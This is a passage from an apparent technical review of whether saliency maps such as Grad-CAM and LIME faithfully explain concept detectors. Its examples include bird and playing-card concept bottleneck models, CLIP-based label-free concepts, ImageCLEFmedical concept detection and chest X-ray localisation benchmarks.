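With α = 0.02, β = 0.3 and s = 10, the bound is about 0.05, or 95 per cent accuracy. The second term is the chance that none of the ten clues is present, assuming the clues occur independently. The colours of a bird's parts are not independent, so the number can't be applied directly to CUB. The theorem shows that such a detector exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

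### Playing cards and a change of labels

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, argue that the labels are at fault rather than the model's design. To test this, they generated versions of a dataset, each with 10,000 images of three playing cards on varied backgrounds. The concepts were the individual cards, such as the four of clubs, and the classes were poker hands.

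The first version used cards drawn at random from all 52. The second balanced the kinds of hand, so some cards occurred together more often than others. Both had labels set per image. The third version used only 11 cards and had labels set per class, as in CUB. For example, every straight flush consisted of the two, three and four of hearts. The two and four never appeared apart, so a detector for either could use the other.

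Concept accuracy was above 99.9 per cent in all three versions, but the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation differed. With labels set per image, most concepts had 70 to 80 per cent of their positive relevance on the correct card. An even split among the three cards would give 33 per cent. With labels set per class, most concepts had a much lower share. The exceptions included the four of clubs, which appeared in two kinds of hand with different cards in each, so the model could learn from the labels to distinguish it from the cards around it.

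The results on random cards also help in judging the bird maps. In the random-card pictures, the other cards give almost no information about whether the four of clubs is present. Always answering "absent" would be right 94.2 per cent of the time, and the detectors were right 99.9 per cent of the time, so each must have used the card it was meant to detect. Layer-wise relevance propagation put most of the relevance on that card. The method can therefore mark the right object when a detector uses it, which makes it less likely that the whole-bird maps were only a fault of the method. The comparison is imperfect because playing cards lie side by side, while a bird's leg is small and joined to its body.

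Furby and colleagues then tried chest X-rays, with 13 findings as concepts. With labels set per image, concept accuracy averaged about 75 per cent, and different findings had clearly different maps. In the per-class versions, which kept only the most common combination of three, four or five findings, all the findings had similar maps. But these results give much weaker support than the playing cards. Even with labels set per image, at best just under 40 per cent of the relevance fell inside radiologists' outlines, and the per-class models did better for some findings, including lung opacity.

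The reply shows that concept bottleneck models can learn to use the right region, but it doesn't show that the bird detectors do. Labelling each image separately would stop a model from learning a leg colour for hidden legs, but it wouldn't be enough on its own. Birds of one species would still share most of their features, so a detector could still infer the leg from the head. Separating the two requires training data that includes birds with the same head but different legs.

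### What carries over to Grad-CAM and LIME

The evidence from maps on birds comes largely from Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Neither Margeloiu and colleagues nor Furby and colleagues (2023) used Grad-CAM or LIME. The conclusion about the detectors still applies to Grad-CAM and LIME checks, because it also rests on tests with edited photographs and covered parts. If a detector infers leg colour from the whole bird, a faithful map from any method should show that. This evidence doesn't establish how Grad-CAM and LIME would behave on these detectors.

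There is some evidence that Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a finer map, can reveal problems caused by correlated concepts. Heidemann and colleagues used it on the 3D shapes and counted how often the brightest point fell on the right shape. At a concept correlation of 0.89, this identified the same faulty icosphere detector as removing the shape did. Furby and colleagues used it on the X-rays, where the maps became alike when the findings always occurred together. Heidemann and colleagues advise using such maps only alongside other tests.

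Plain Grad-CAM's grid would be too coarse to isolate a bird's leg, even if the detector used the leg. The last grid in Inception-v3, the network that Koh and colleagues trained on the birds, has only 8 × 8 cells, so a thin leg would share its cell with the background or the belly.

LIME can give weight to a part even when covering that part alone doesn't change the detector's output, as with the two striped wings described earlier. If a detector outputs "grey legs" whenever the head, the belly or the legs are visible, LIME gives all three the same weight. A user who asks for only one patch might be shown the legs and conclude that the detector works properly.

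## Concepts named by a language model and scored with CLIP

Label-free concept bottleneck models use no human concept labels. A language model writes the list of concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, replaces the annotators. These detectors can go wrong in a similar way to the bird detectors, which learned from labels that described the species rather than the photograph. A text can fit a class of images even when nothing it names is visible in a particular image.

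### From class names to concept scores

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both produce embeddings, lists of numbers of the same length. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) explains that training raises the similarity between an image and its own description and lowers its similarity to the other descriptions in the batch. If u is the embedding of a photograph and t the embedding of "striped wing", the concept score is their cosine similarity:

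s = (u · t) / (|u| |t|)

No particular value of s separates images that show a concept from images that don't. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) rescales each concept's scores so that the lowest-scoring training image gets 0 and the highest gets 1. At least one training image therefore gets a 1 for "striped wing" even if no bird in the collection has a striped wing.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) introduced the best-known design, and *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes its steps. GPT-3 answers prompts such as "List the most important features for recognizing" a given class. Filters then remove unsuitable answers, including those too close to the class name. CLIP scores every training image for each remaining concept, and a linear layer on top of an ordinary image network learns to reproduce each concept's pattern of scores across the images. The method drops any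 concept for which the layer's pattern has a similarity below 0.45 to CLIP's on validation images. A final layer predicts the class from the remaining concepts, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

The validation step compares the layer with CLIP, not with the photographs. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes CLIP's similarities as the ground truth in this kind of training. A detector that matched CLIP perfectly would therefore also repeat CLIP's mistakes.

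### High scores for absent concepts

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP's score for a concept depends on the concept being in the picture. For each pair of classes, they chose a concept that belongs to the first class but not the second. They compared CLIP's average score for the concept on images of the first class that show it, images of the first class that don't, and images of the second class.

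| Images | First class, concept visible | First class, concept not visible | Second class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

A failure is a comparison in which the images without the concept score higher than those with it. A score unaffected by the concept's presence would fail about half the time, as CLIP's did on the birds. CLIP's score drops clearly for the second class, so it depends much more on the image's class than on whether the concept is visible.

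The images without the concept included many more close-ups than the images with it. Kazmierczak and colleagues say close-ups raise CLIP's scores. This imbalance could hide a real response to the concept. Comparing each photograph with a copy that has the part edited out would be a cleaner test.

They also tried to remove the influence of context by giving more weight to the parts of CLIP whose activity overlapped with outlines of the concepts. Detection within a class rose only from 0.49 to 0.53 for birds and from 0.50 to 0.60 for ImageNet, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

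Class accuracy does not reveal this fault. Replacing CLIP's scores with the corrected ones changed species accuracy only from 65.05 to 64.90 per cent, because a "tail" score that actually measures how much the bird looks like a certain species is still useful for naming the species. Tests of a concept's effect on the class have the same limit. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) run such tests in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* by inserting and deleting named concepts inside a frozen classifier.

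*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) separates the two meanings by giving each concept two labels. One records whether an object detector found the concept in the image, and the other records how closely the concept relates to the text paired with the image, such as the class name.

If the "tail" score is high but the tail is outside the frame, no heatmap can correctly locate the tail. A faithful map would highlight whatever made the bird look like its species. The first step in reading a heatmap is therefore to check whether the tail is visible in the photograph.

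### Grad-CAM on a similarity score

Grad-CAM can start from a cosine similarity because the similarity is differentiable, but dividing by the length of the image embedding changes what the map means. Suppose an encoder averages each of its feature maps and uses the averages as the image embedding. A photograph has an average of 3 for stripes and 4 for bark, and the text "striped" has an embedding of 1 for stripes and 0 for bark. The cosine similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

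| Feature | Average | Gradient of the similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3 | 0.128 | 0.384 |
| Bark | 4 | −0.096 | −0.384 |

Bark has a negative gradient, although the text is unrelated to it, because any content other than stripes turns the embedding away from "striped". The two products always cancel in an encoder like this, because lengthening the embedding doesn't change the cosine. The map before the ReLU therefore sums to zero whatever the score is, whereas for a linear detector on pooled features it sums to the score minus the bias.

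If the software doesn't divide by the image vector's length, the gradients become 1 and 0. A cell with 3 for stripes and 4 for bark is then bright, but with the cosine it is blank. Two people who both report using Grad-CAM on an image-text score may therefore get different maps from the same model.

### Putting patch tokens back on a grid

Most label-free models use a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. The encoder divides a photograph 224 pixels wide into, for example, a 14 × 14 grid of patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. It also adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. In every layer, a step called attention lets each token take in information from all the others. CLIP's image embedding comes from the class token after the last layer.

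A transformer has no feature maps, so Grad-CAM needs a substitute. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual one. The software takes the tokens at some layer, sets the class token aside and arranges the other 196 in their original order. The first number from every token makes up the first "feature map", the second number makes up the second, and so on. The rest of the calculation is unchanged.

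The usual advice to choose the last layer fails here because only the class token passes from that layer to the score. The final patch tokens don't affect the score, and Wall and colleagues found that maps from that layer can be nearly blank. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) notes that CLIP's training doesn't use those tokens either.

Maps from earlier layers lose some of the link between a token and its place in the picture. By those layers, the token for a patch of branch may hold information about the wing, but the grid still places it at the branch. In a convolutional network, by contrast, a cell's information comes mostly from the pixels near its centre. Kazmierczak and colleagues also had to filter out tokens with unusually large values, which seem to store information about the whole image and leave hot spots with no spatial meaning. *TextCAM* (2025) reports that token mixing can also make Grad-CAM-style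 weights less stable on some transformers.

There is also no agreed way to apply Grad-CAM to a transformer. The user has to choose a layer, a place within the layer, and whether the weights come from the gradients of the patch tokens or of the class token. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible maps for one photograph and one standard transformer. In their examples, some maps highlight the dog that the model recognised, and others look almost like the reverse of those maps. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 justified the adaptation or cited work that had made one. The sample covers only a few publishers, but the missing justification matters wherever a heatmap is used as evidence, because the author may have chosen the most convincing of many possible maps.

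CLIP's score can also be mapped to the image more directly. Before it is divided by the image embedding's length, the score is a sum of contributions from patches at each layer, plus a remainder. In Kazmierczak and colleagues' comparison, which measured localisation rather than faithfulness, summing the contributions for each patch outlined ImageNet objects with a mean IoU of 57.1 per cent, against 44.5 per cent for Grad-CAM.

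### The Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model

Many label-free models avoid the transformer problem because they use CLIP only during training. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Grad-CAM to inspect two of them, the original label-free design and VLG-CBM, which learns from an object detector's findings instead of CLIP's scores. In both, the concept detector is a linear layer on the pooled features of a ResNet-50. For such a detector, Grad-CAM's map before the ReLU is exact over the cells of the last convolutional layer, though not over the pixels, so Grad-CAM's averaging can't be the cause of heat on the wrong cells.

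The maps often marked irrelevant regions or several parts at once. For "pink mouth" on a hamster, both models' maps marked the area around the eye. The researchers also annotated 300 images from each of three collections and 100 photographs of skin disease. They kept the region of each map above half its maximum and checked whether it contained the point annotated for the concept's part. On cars, the region contained that point for 38.3 per cent of concepts with the original design and 20.9 per cent with VLG-CBM.

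The paper's own model learns where each concept should appear in a bird photograph. CLIP scores overlapping patches of the photograph, one for each cell of a 7 × 7 grid, against concepts such as "black beak". Each concept also has a prototype, a list of numbers comparable with a cell's features. For each cell, the model takes the seven concepts with the highest CLIP scores and mixes their prototypes according to each prototype's similarity to the cell. Training the model to predict the species from the average of these mixtures pushes each prototype towards the appearance of the part it represents. The similarities between a prototype and each of the cells form the target map for that concept.

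The model also computes V, each concept's Grad-CAM map before the ReLU. Training minimises

species loss + α × (difference between V and the target maps) + β × (species loss from the prototypes)

with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 for birds.

| Images | Measure | Original label-free | VLG-CBM | Locality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Class accuracy | 73.2% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| Birds | Marked region contains the part's point | 65.3% | 53.8% | 72.4% |
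| Birds | IoU with the part's box | 28.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Birds | Share of the box covered | 37.6% | 30.6% | 51.2% |
| Birds | Fall in score when the box is blacked out | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.177 |
| Cars | Class accuracy | 70.2% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Cars | Marked region contains the part's point | 38.3% | 20.9% | 71.6% |
| Cars | IoU with the part's box | 18.2% | 11.7% | 30.4% |
| Cars | Share of the box covered | 26.8% | 16.1% | 53.2% |
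| Cars | Fall in score when the box is blacked out | 0.037 | 0.073 | 0.156 |

The improvement on birds is smaller than it looks. A map that marked the whole photograph would contain every point and cover every box. IoU penalises marking too much, and it hardly rose. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the marked region grew from about 0.7 to 1.2 times the area of the box. On cars, IoU rose by 12 points, so larger regions can't fully explain the improvement.

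### What a better map proves

Jeon and colleagues trained the model to produce good Grad-CAM maps and then used those maps to judge it. The result is still informative because the target maps came from CLIP and the prototypes, while people drew the boxes, so the agreement shows that the targets were often in the right place. Because the map is exact over the cells, training that moves the heat to the wing also moves the evidence to the wing's cells.

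But the evidence may not come from the wing's pixels. Training also changes the layers below, which could learn to carry information about the bird's head into the cells over its wing. The map would then highlight the wing even though the detector still relied on the head, and only a test that changes the photograph can rule this out.

Jeon and colleagues blacked out the box around the part, and the new model's concept scores fell further than the other models' on all four collections. On birds, though, its scores still kept 79 per cent of their value on average. Unlike Raman and colleagues, they didn't black out unrelated regions for comparison, so the new model may be more sensitive to black patches anywhere. On cars, the test and the maps rank the two older models in opposite order, because VLG-CBM had the worse maps but its scores fell about twice as far when the part was blacked out.

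Better localisation doesn't solve the problem of absent concepts either. The localisation loss compares the two maps after a softmax, so it stays the same when an equal amount is added to every cell of V, even though this raises the concept score. The loss therefore trains the model to look for a tail in the right place, but not to judge whether the photograph shows one. The researchers drew maps only for concepts that GPT-4o judged present, and they had told it to answer yes when unsure. In a separate run with the bird collection's own concepts and labels, 62.8 per cent of the concepts that the new model relied on most were present, compared with 55.2 per cent for VLG-CBM and 23.7 per cent for the original design.

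### Measuring importance, existence and location

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose three measures that separate these questions. They tested them on a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, whose concept activation vectors were learned from human bird labels, using roughly 100 positive and 100 negative examples per concept. The results therefore don't cover CLIP, but the measures also suit label-free models.

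The concept global importance metric compares a concept's weights for all 200 species with human annotations of the extent to which each species has the concept. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, and 1 is ideal. One variant replaces the weights with the average concept values, and another replaces them with those values multiplied by the weights.

For a single image, a concept's importance is its value multiplied by its weight for the predicted species. The concept existence metric is the share of the most important concepts that the labels mark as present. The concept location metric is the share whose heatmap region contains the annotated centre of the matching body part.

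The heatmaps come from concept activation mapping, which sums the last feature maps, weighting each by the corresponding entry in the concept vector. Apart from a constant factor, this is Grad-CAM without the ReLU.

The global scores varied widely, and many were negative. For "black eye colour" the score was −0.63, so the model tended to use the concept in the opposite way to the annotations. The most important concept was present in 49.3 per cent of test images, or 55.4 per cent of those the model classified correctly. Among the top five concepts, 41.2 per cent were present.

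Some of these absent concepts may be legitimate evidence. A concept's value and weight can both be negative, which makes their product positive. For one American redstart, which has a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat". The model may have used the lack of a white throat as a reason to choose the redstart. The metric counts this as an error, and a reader who saw only the words "white throat" would be misled. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by value alone, the top concept was present 84.3 per cent of the time. Much of the problem therefore lies in how the model uses the concepts rather than in how it detects them.

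The location results are poor. The region for the top concept contained the part's centre 13.3 per cent of the time when the hottest twelfth of the image was marked, and 59.0 per cent of the time when half was marked. Randomly placed regions of the same sizes would contain it about 8 and 50 per cent of the time. Always marking the middle of the photograph might well do better than the maps.

### CE-FAM and its region metric

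*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) attaches a small branch to an existing classifier and trains it to imitate CLIP's image embedding from the classifier's feature maps. The concept score is the similarity between the branch's output and the embedding of a text, and Grad-CAM draws a map for this score at each layer. To choose a layer, the method masks the most important channels one by one and takes the layer where the score falls most. The map explains the branch's score, which only approximates CLIP's.

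Their metric, Normalized Region Accuracy, avoids picking a single threshold. It keeps the top n per cent of the map, computes the IoU for each n and takes the area under the resulting curve. Large objects give a large area even for a random map, so the metric rescales it:

(area − area for a random map) / (area for an ideal map − area for a random map)

Here 0 means no better than random and 1 means ideal.

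Kuroki and Yamasaki compared CE-FAM with two methods that represent a concept by a single channel. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) matches a channel with the concept whose CLIP scores rise and fall with the channel's activity across many images. WWW matches a channel with concepts that have high CLIP scores on the images that activate the channel most.

| Network | CE-FAM | CLIP-Dissect | WWW |
|---|---|---|---|
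| ResNet-50 | 0.239 | 0.220 | 0.180 |
| Vision transformer | 0.273 | 0.105 | 0.232 |

These figures use each method's first choice of map on images with outlined objects, parts, colours and materials. CE-FAM's lead on ResNet-50 is small, but its average covers every concept, while the other methods' averages leave out concepts they couldn't match with a channel. Only 14.9 per cent of CE-FAM's ResNet-50 maps scored above 0.5, against 10.5 per cent for CLIP-Dissect and 4.8 per cent for WWW. The paper's main comparison has higher figures, including 0.361 for CE-FAM on ResNet-50, because it picks the best of four maps using the annotated mask, which someone checking a detector on a new photograph wouldn't have. In that comparison, CLIP-Dissect did better than CE-FAM on colours, with 0.393 against 0.294.

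Region metrics need an outline of the concept, so they normally leave out images where the concept is absent. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) includes an absent concept as a control. On photographs of indigo buntings, the maps for "blue-gray body" peaked inside the annotated mask 96.7 per cent of the time and overlapped it much more than the maps for "red face", which the species lacks. The control covers only one species, and a body is much easier to locate than a wing bar.

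## Findings and concepts in medical images

It takes a radiologist to judge whether a heatmap marks a pleural effusion, so medical researchers ask experts to rate the heatmaps, or to outline the findings so that software can measure how much the two overlap. Both methods check whether a heatmap marks the place where a disease appears, but neither can show whether the detector used those pixels.

The ImageCLEFmedical Caption task, a competition held every year since 2017, combines concept detection with expert ratings of explanations. *Overview of ImageCLEFmedical 2025* (Damm, Pakull and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine teams entered the concept detection subtask of the ninth edition and two entered the explainability subtask.

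### Labels taken from captions

A concept detection system takes a radiology image and returns a list of terms from the Unified Medical Language System, a standard vocabulary. The images are figures from open-access journal articles, with 80,091 for training, 17,277 for validation and 19,267 for testing. The overview gives two counts of the different concepts in the training set, 1,949 and 1,973. *AUEB NLP Group at ImageCLEFmedical Caption 2025* (Chatzipapadopoulou, Pantelidis and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,479 concepts across the training and validation images combined, with an average of about three per image.

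People labelled the type of scan by hand, but a program extracted most of the other concepts from the figure captions. Like the species-level bird labels, these extracted labels can be wrong about an individual picture. In one example, the caption of a chest CT describes a pleural effusion that has shrunk "in the mediastinal window setting", which refers to the grey levels chosen to display the scan. The labels include "mediastinum", the space between the lungs, and nothing else in the caption explains why. The label happens to be right, since a chest CT normally shows the mediastinum, but the program would have assigned it whatever the image showed.

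Published figures also contain arrows. The word "arrow" appears 23,065 times in the 97,368 captions that Chatzipapadopoulou and colleagues examined. A detector could learn a spurious association between an arrow at the base of a lung and "pleural effusion". Because the tip of the arrow touches the finding, a coarse heatmap would look correct whether the detector used the arrow or the finding. Erasing only the arrow and recomputing the concept score would help determine which one it used.

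Many of the concepts have no location in the image. CT, plain X-ray, MRI and ultrasound account for nearly 30 per cent of all labels, and there is no correct region for a Grad-CAM or LIME map of "CT" to highlight. The rarest labels include "differential diagnosis" and "CT follow-up", which are each attached to a single image and don't name anything a radiologist could outline.

### What the competition score rewards

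The organisers compute an F1 score for each image and average the scores over the test set:

F1 = 2 × correct concepts / (concepts predicted + concepts in the labels)

If the labels are "CT", "chest" and "pleural effusion", a system that outputs only "CT" scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.5. The winning system averaged 0.5888. A secondary score counts only the labels people assigned by hand, which are the type of scan and, for X-rays, the part of the body.

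| Team | How the system detects concepts | F1 | Secondary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUEB NLP Group | Several convolutional networks combined | 0.5888 | 0.9484 |
| DeepLens | Two convolutional networks combined | 0.5766 | 0.9299 |
| UIT-Oggy | Convolutional network with attention for each concept | 0.5613 | 0.9104 |
| DS4DH | Transformer that writes a sequence of concept codes | 0.5225 | 0.8672 |
| JJ-VMed | Vision-language model that writes concept names | 0.3982 | 0.8329 |
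| UMUTeam | Concepts extracted from generated captions | 0.2398 | 0.5377 |

DS4DH found that its model used only 15 different concepts and averaged 1.3 per image. A modified version used 103 concepts and averaged 3.0 per image, but its F1 was lower. A system can therefore score close to the leaders while leaving out nearly every disease in the vocabulary. Checking a "pleural effusion" detection requires the accuracy for that concept, because the overall F1 is a poor guide to it.

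### Applying Grad-CAM and LIME to these detectors

The convolutional networks in the competition suit Grad-CAM well, because they have feature maps and a separate sigmoid output for each concept. Even so, the map for the winning design isn't an exact division of the score. Chatzipapadopoulou and colleagues pooled each feature map with the generalised mean,

((1/Z) Σᵢⱼ A(i, j)^p)^(1/p)

where the network learns p during training. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum.

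Suppose p is 3, a feature map has two cells with activations of 3 and 1, and the concept's weight for the map is 1. The pooled value is 2.41. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient splits it into 2.32 and 0.09. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients before multiplying, which gives 1.29 and 0.43. After rescaling, the weaker cell is a third as bright as the stronger one, although in the first calculation it contributed 4 per cent as much.

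The winning team combined the outputs of several networks. A Grad-CAM map explains one network at a time, but LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it could explain the combination as a whole.

The systems that write text are harder to explain. JJ-VMed's model lists concepts in Spanish, and a program then matches the words to codes. The model has no output dedicated to "pleural effusion", so Grad-CAM would have to start from the probability of the words that name it, and that probability also depends on the words the model has already written.

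### Boxes drawn by a different model

For the explainability subtask, a radiologist chose 16 test images, two for each of eight types of scan. Each team captioned them with its own model and then explained the captions visually, so the subtask didn't test explanations of concept scores. The organisers allowed any method. ImageCLEF (2024) announced that a radiologist would judge the results for interpretability, relevance and creativity, and did not list faithfulness as a criterion.

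Neither team used Grad-CAM or LIME. The AUEB group extracted medical terms from its captions and prompted GPT-4o, a separate vision-language model, to draw a box around each one in the image.

*JJ-VMed* (Angulo and Aguilar, 2025) used a longer chain of models. A language model merged the caption with the detected concepts. GPT-4o then estimated a box for each term or the position of an arrow's tip, and GPT-4.1 checked the result. Where there was an arrow but no box, the software placed a 40-by-40-pixel box, so some explanations may have relied on arrows already printed on the figure. Another model turned the boxes into outlines. A general-purpose object detector added further regions, along with some non-medical labels. The team also submitted heatmaps, which could easily be mistaken for saliency maps but showed the confidence of the models that ran after concept detection.

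One radiologist rated both entries on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What the radiologist rated | AUEB NLP Group | JJ-VMed |
|---|---|---|
| Caption (average of four criteria) | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Visualisation (average of three criteria) | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Method as a whole | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Overall | 3.2 | 2.6 |

The boxes were often in the wrong place, the wrong size or wrongly labelled, and many covered only part of the structure or missed it. Four of the eight criteria concern the caption, so a well-written caption can raise the overall score of a poor explanation.

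The 4.0 for the AUEB group's method is the most informative rating because it shows that an expert can approve of an explanation that contains no information about how the model reached its output. Damm and colleagues point out that the method doesn't involve the captioning model at all and therefore gives no reason to trust that model's predictions. If a different model had written the same captions, GPT-4o would have received the same input. However, this is only one radiologist's rating, and it measured how meaningful the method was, which is not necessarily the same as how faithful it was.

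Angulo and Aguilar acknowledge that their method can't show why the captioning model fails. They defend it as an independent check of whether the image contains evidence for the caption. A reliable check of this kind would be useful because it would catch a reported effusion that isn't there. They say their system can detect such invented findings, but the radiologist rated the match between picture and caption at 1.9, which gives little reason to rely on it. Even a perfect version would test only whether the caption was correct, not whether the model had used the right evidence.

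Damm and colleagues recommend attention maps, Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation because, they argue, these methods highlight the regions that influenced the output. They are right that an explanation has to be computed from the model it explains, but this doesn't guarantee that it is faithful, since Grad-CAM can produce many different maps for a single transformer. After the competition, Angulo and Aguilar produced a Grad-CAM map for an updated version of their system, but one example image isn't enough to tell whether the map is accurate.

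### The 2026 edition

ImageCLEF's (2025) description of the 2026 task again set no technical limits on explanations, although the organisers had planned to encourage ones computed from the captioning model. Three teams took part. The averages below for captions and visualisations are calculated from the radiologist's ratings listed in the results.

| Entry | Caption | Visualisation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
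| Hoque, Morgan State University | 3.98 | 3.13 | 3.69 |
| Tewari, Indian Institute of Technology | 2.53 | 2.83 | 2.85 |
| Freitas, Universidade Estadual de Campinas | 3.83 | 1.37 | 2.83 |

The last two entries have almost the same overall score, but the radiologist rated Tewari's visualisations about twice as highly as Freitas's. Two of Freitas's three visualisation ratings were the lowest possible. The overall column is therefore unsuitable for comparing explanation methods.

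In concept detection, nine of the eleven teams had F1 scores between 0.5594 and 0.5790. One of the other two had an F1 of 0.2739 but a secondary F1 of 0.9349, close to the best of 0.9657, so it recognised scan types and body regions almost as well as the leaders but did badly on the full list of concepts. A new subtask used concepts taken from newly generated captions instead of the published ones, which adds another step where a label can stop matching the image.

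These detectors would be a good test case for concept maps. *DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmedical 2026* (2026) links to the public concept detection code of the group that, judging by its team name, came first. However, the collection's labels have no outlines, so radiologists would have to draw them before anyone could measure localisation.

### Chest X-rays with outlined findings

Chest X-ray collections already have such outlines. The best-known comparison, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* by Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), tested seven saliency methods on ten findings. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, probably because such findings are hard to locate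 on a coarse grid.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found a similar gap with two classifiers. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5 per cent of 520 findings with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and for 38.1 per cent with a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point of each finding hit the outline 88.8 per cent of the time, so vague annotation can't account for most of Grad-CAM's misses.

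The study also covers larger sets of findings from three collections, including the classifiers' home collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| Collection | Findings | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, United States | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% |
| VinDr-CXR, Vietnam | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% |

DenseNet-121 did worst on the Vietnamese images, but its maps were no better on images from its training source than on those from Stanford. The collections differ in their patients and in how the X-rays were taken, so these figures don't isolate the effect of moving to a new hospital. According to the study, Grad-CAM explains the transformer poorly. This fits the difficulties with patch tokens described earlier, although the two classifiers may also have relied on different evidence.

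Results also varied greatly by finding. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, DenseNet-121's maps hit the outline 96.4 per cent of the time on the NIH images. The heart is large and is in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a fixed point over its usual position might hit the outline nearly as often. The high hit rate is therefore weak evidence that the method would find a small nodule.

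When a Grad-CAM or LIME map misses the finding, the map may be wrong, or the detector may be relying on something else in the image. Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and pleural effusions, so an effusion detector could learn to rely partly on the heart. A faithful map would then mark the heart and miss the effusion.

### What an expert's approval can support

Before outlines were widely available, researchers often showed a few maps to a radiologist. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) did this with the classifier CheXpert-Shifa-NET. In one X-ray, the classifier correctly reported pneumonia and pleural effusion. The Grad-CAM map for pneumonia highlighted the affected area, but the map for effusion highlighted an area outside the expected region. The paper still concludes that the classifier identifies disease regions precisely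 and that this supports its potential for clinical use.

The effusion map was a reason to investigate. If it misrepresented the detector, the plausible pneumonia map from the same method is also less reassuring. Counting good maps as evidence for a detector while setting bad ones aside would make almost any detector look sound.

Comparing saliency maps with radiologists' eye movements avoids relying on a few hand-picked examples. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, used eye-tracking recordings from five radiologists. On one measure, the maps agreed with the radiologists' gaze about as well as different radiologists agreed with each other, which they take as a sign that Grad-CAM could mimic a radiologist's attention. The comparison did not separate the maps by finding, so it can't show whether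 the map for "effusion" marks the effusion. Radiologists also look at many places that they then rule out. Even perfect agreement with their gaze would show only that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful to how the detector produced its output.

Suppose, then, that a radiologist approves a set of Grad-CAM and LIME maps. This supports the claim that the maps mark clinically meaningful regions in those images. It doesn't yet support the claim that the detector uses those regions. Bayes' rule gives the missing quantity, the ratio

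P(expert approves | detector uses the finding) / P(expert approves | detector uses something else)

Once the image and the caption are fixed, the captioning model has no further influence on the boxes that GPT-4o drew, so this ratio is 1 for those boxes and the expert's approval provides no evidence about what the captioning model used. Grad-CAM and LIME maps do depend on the detector, so the ratio can be above 1, but the expert's ratings alone can't show by how much. If both methods tended to mark the middle of the chest, the expert would approve their maps for many detectors, good and bad.

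The number of maps checked also limits the conclusion. If a radiologist approved all 16 maps in a random sample, up to about 17 per cent of the detector's other maps could still be unacceptable, at the 95 per cent confidence level. This estimate doesn't apply to hand-picked images. Approval of several cardiomegaly maps is weak evidence about nodule maps, so each finding needs its own sample.

Experts contribute more when they suggest what else a detector might be using. A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlight a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) may notice that a chest drain, the tube used to treat it, runs through the same area. The heatmap can't show which one the detector is using, but researchers can test the detector on patients who have a pneumothorax and no drain, and on patients whose drain is still in place after the lung has re-expanded.

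## Tests of whether Grad-CAM follows the model

A radiologist could approve a Grad-CAM map that would have looked the same for any detector. One can check for this by changing the detector and drawing the map again. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed, but other tests showed that it can still highlight parts of the image that the network did not use.

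### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues took a trained network, replaced the weights of its output layer with random numbers and redrew the maps. They then randomised the layers below it, one after another, until nothing the network had learned was left. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained.

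Another test compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. Training on the shuffled labels continued until the network got more than 95 per cent of them right. A network can do this only by memorising the training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of the network trained on the true labels. The test used small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

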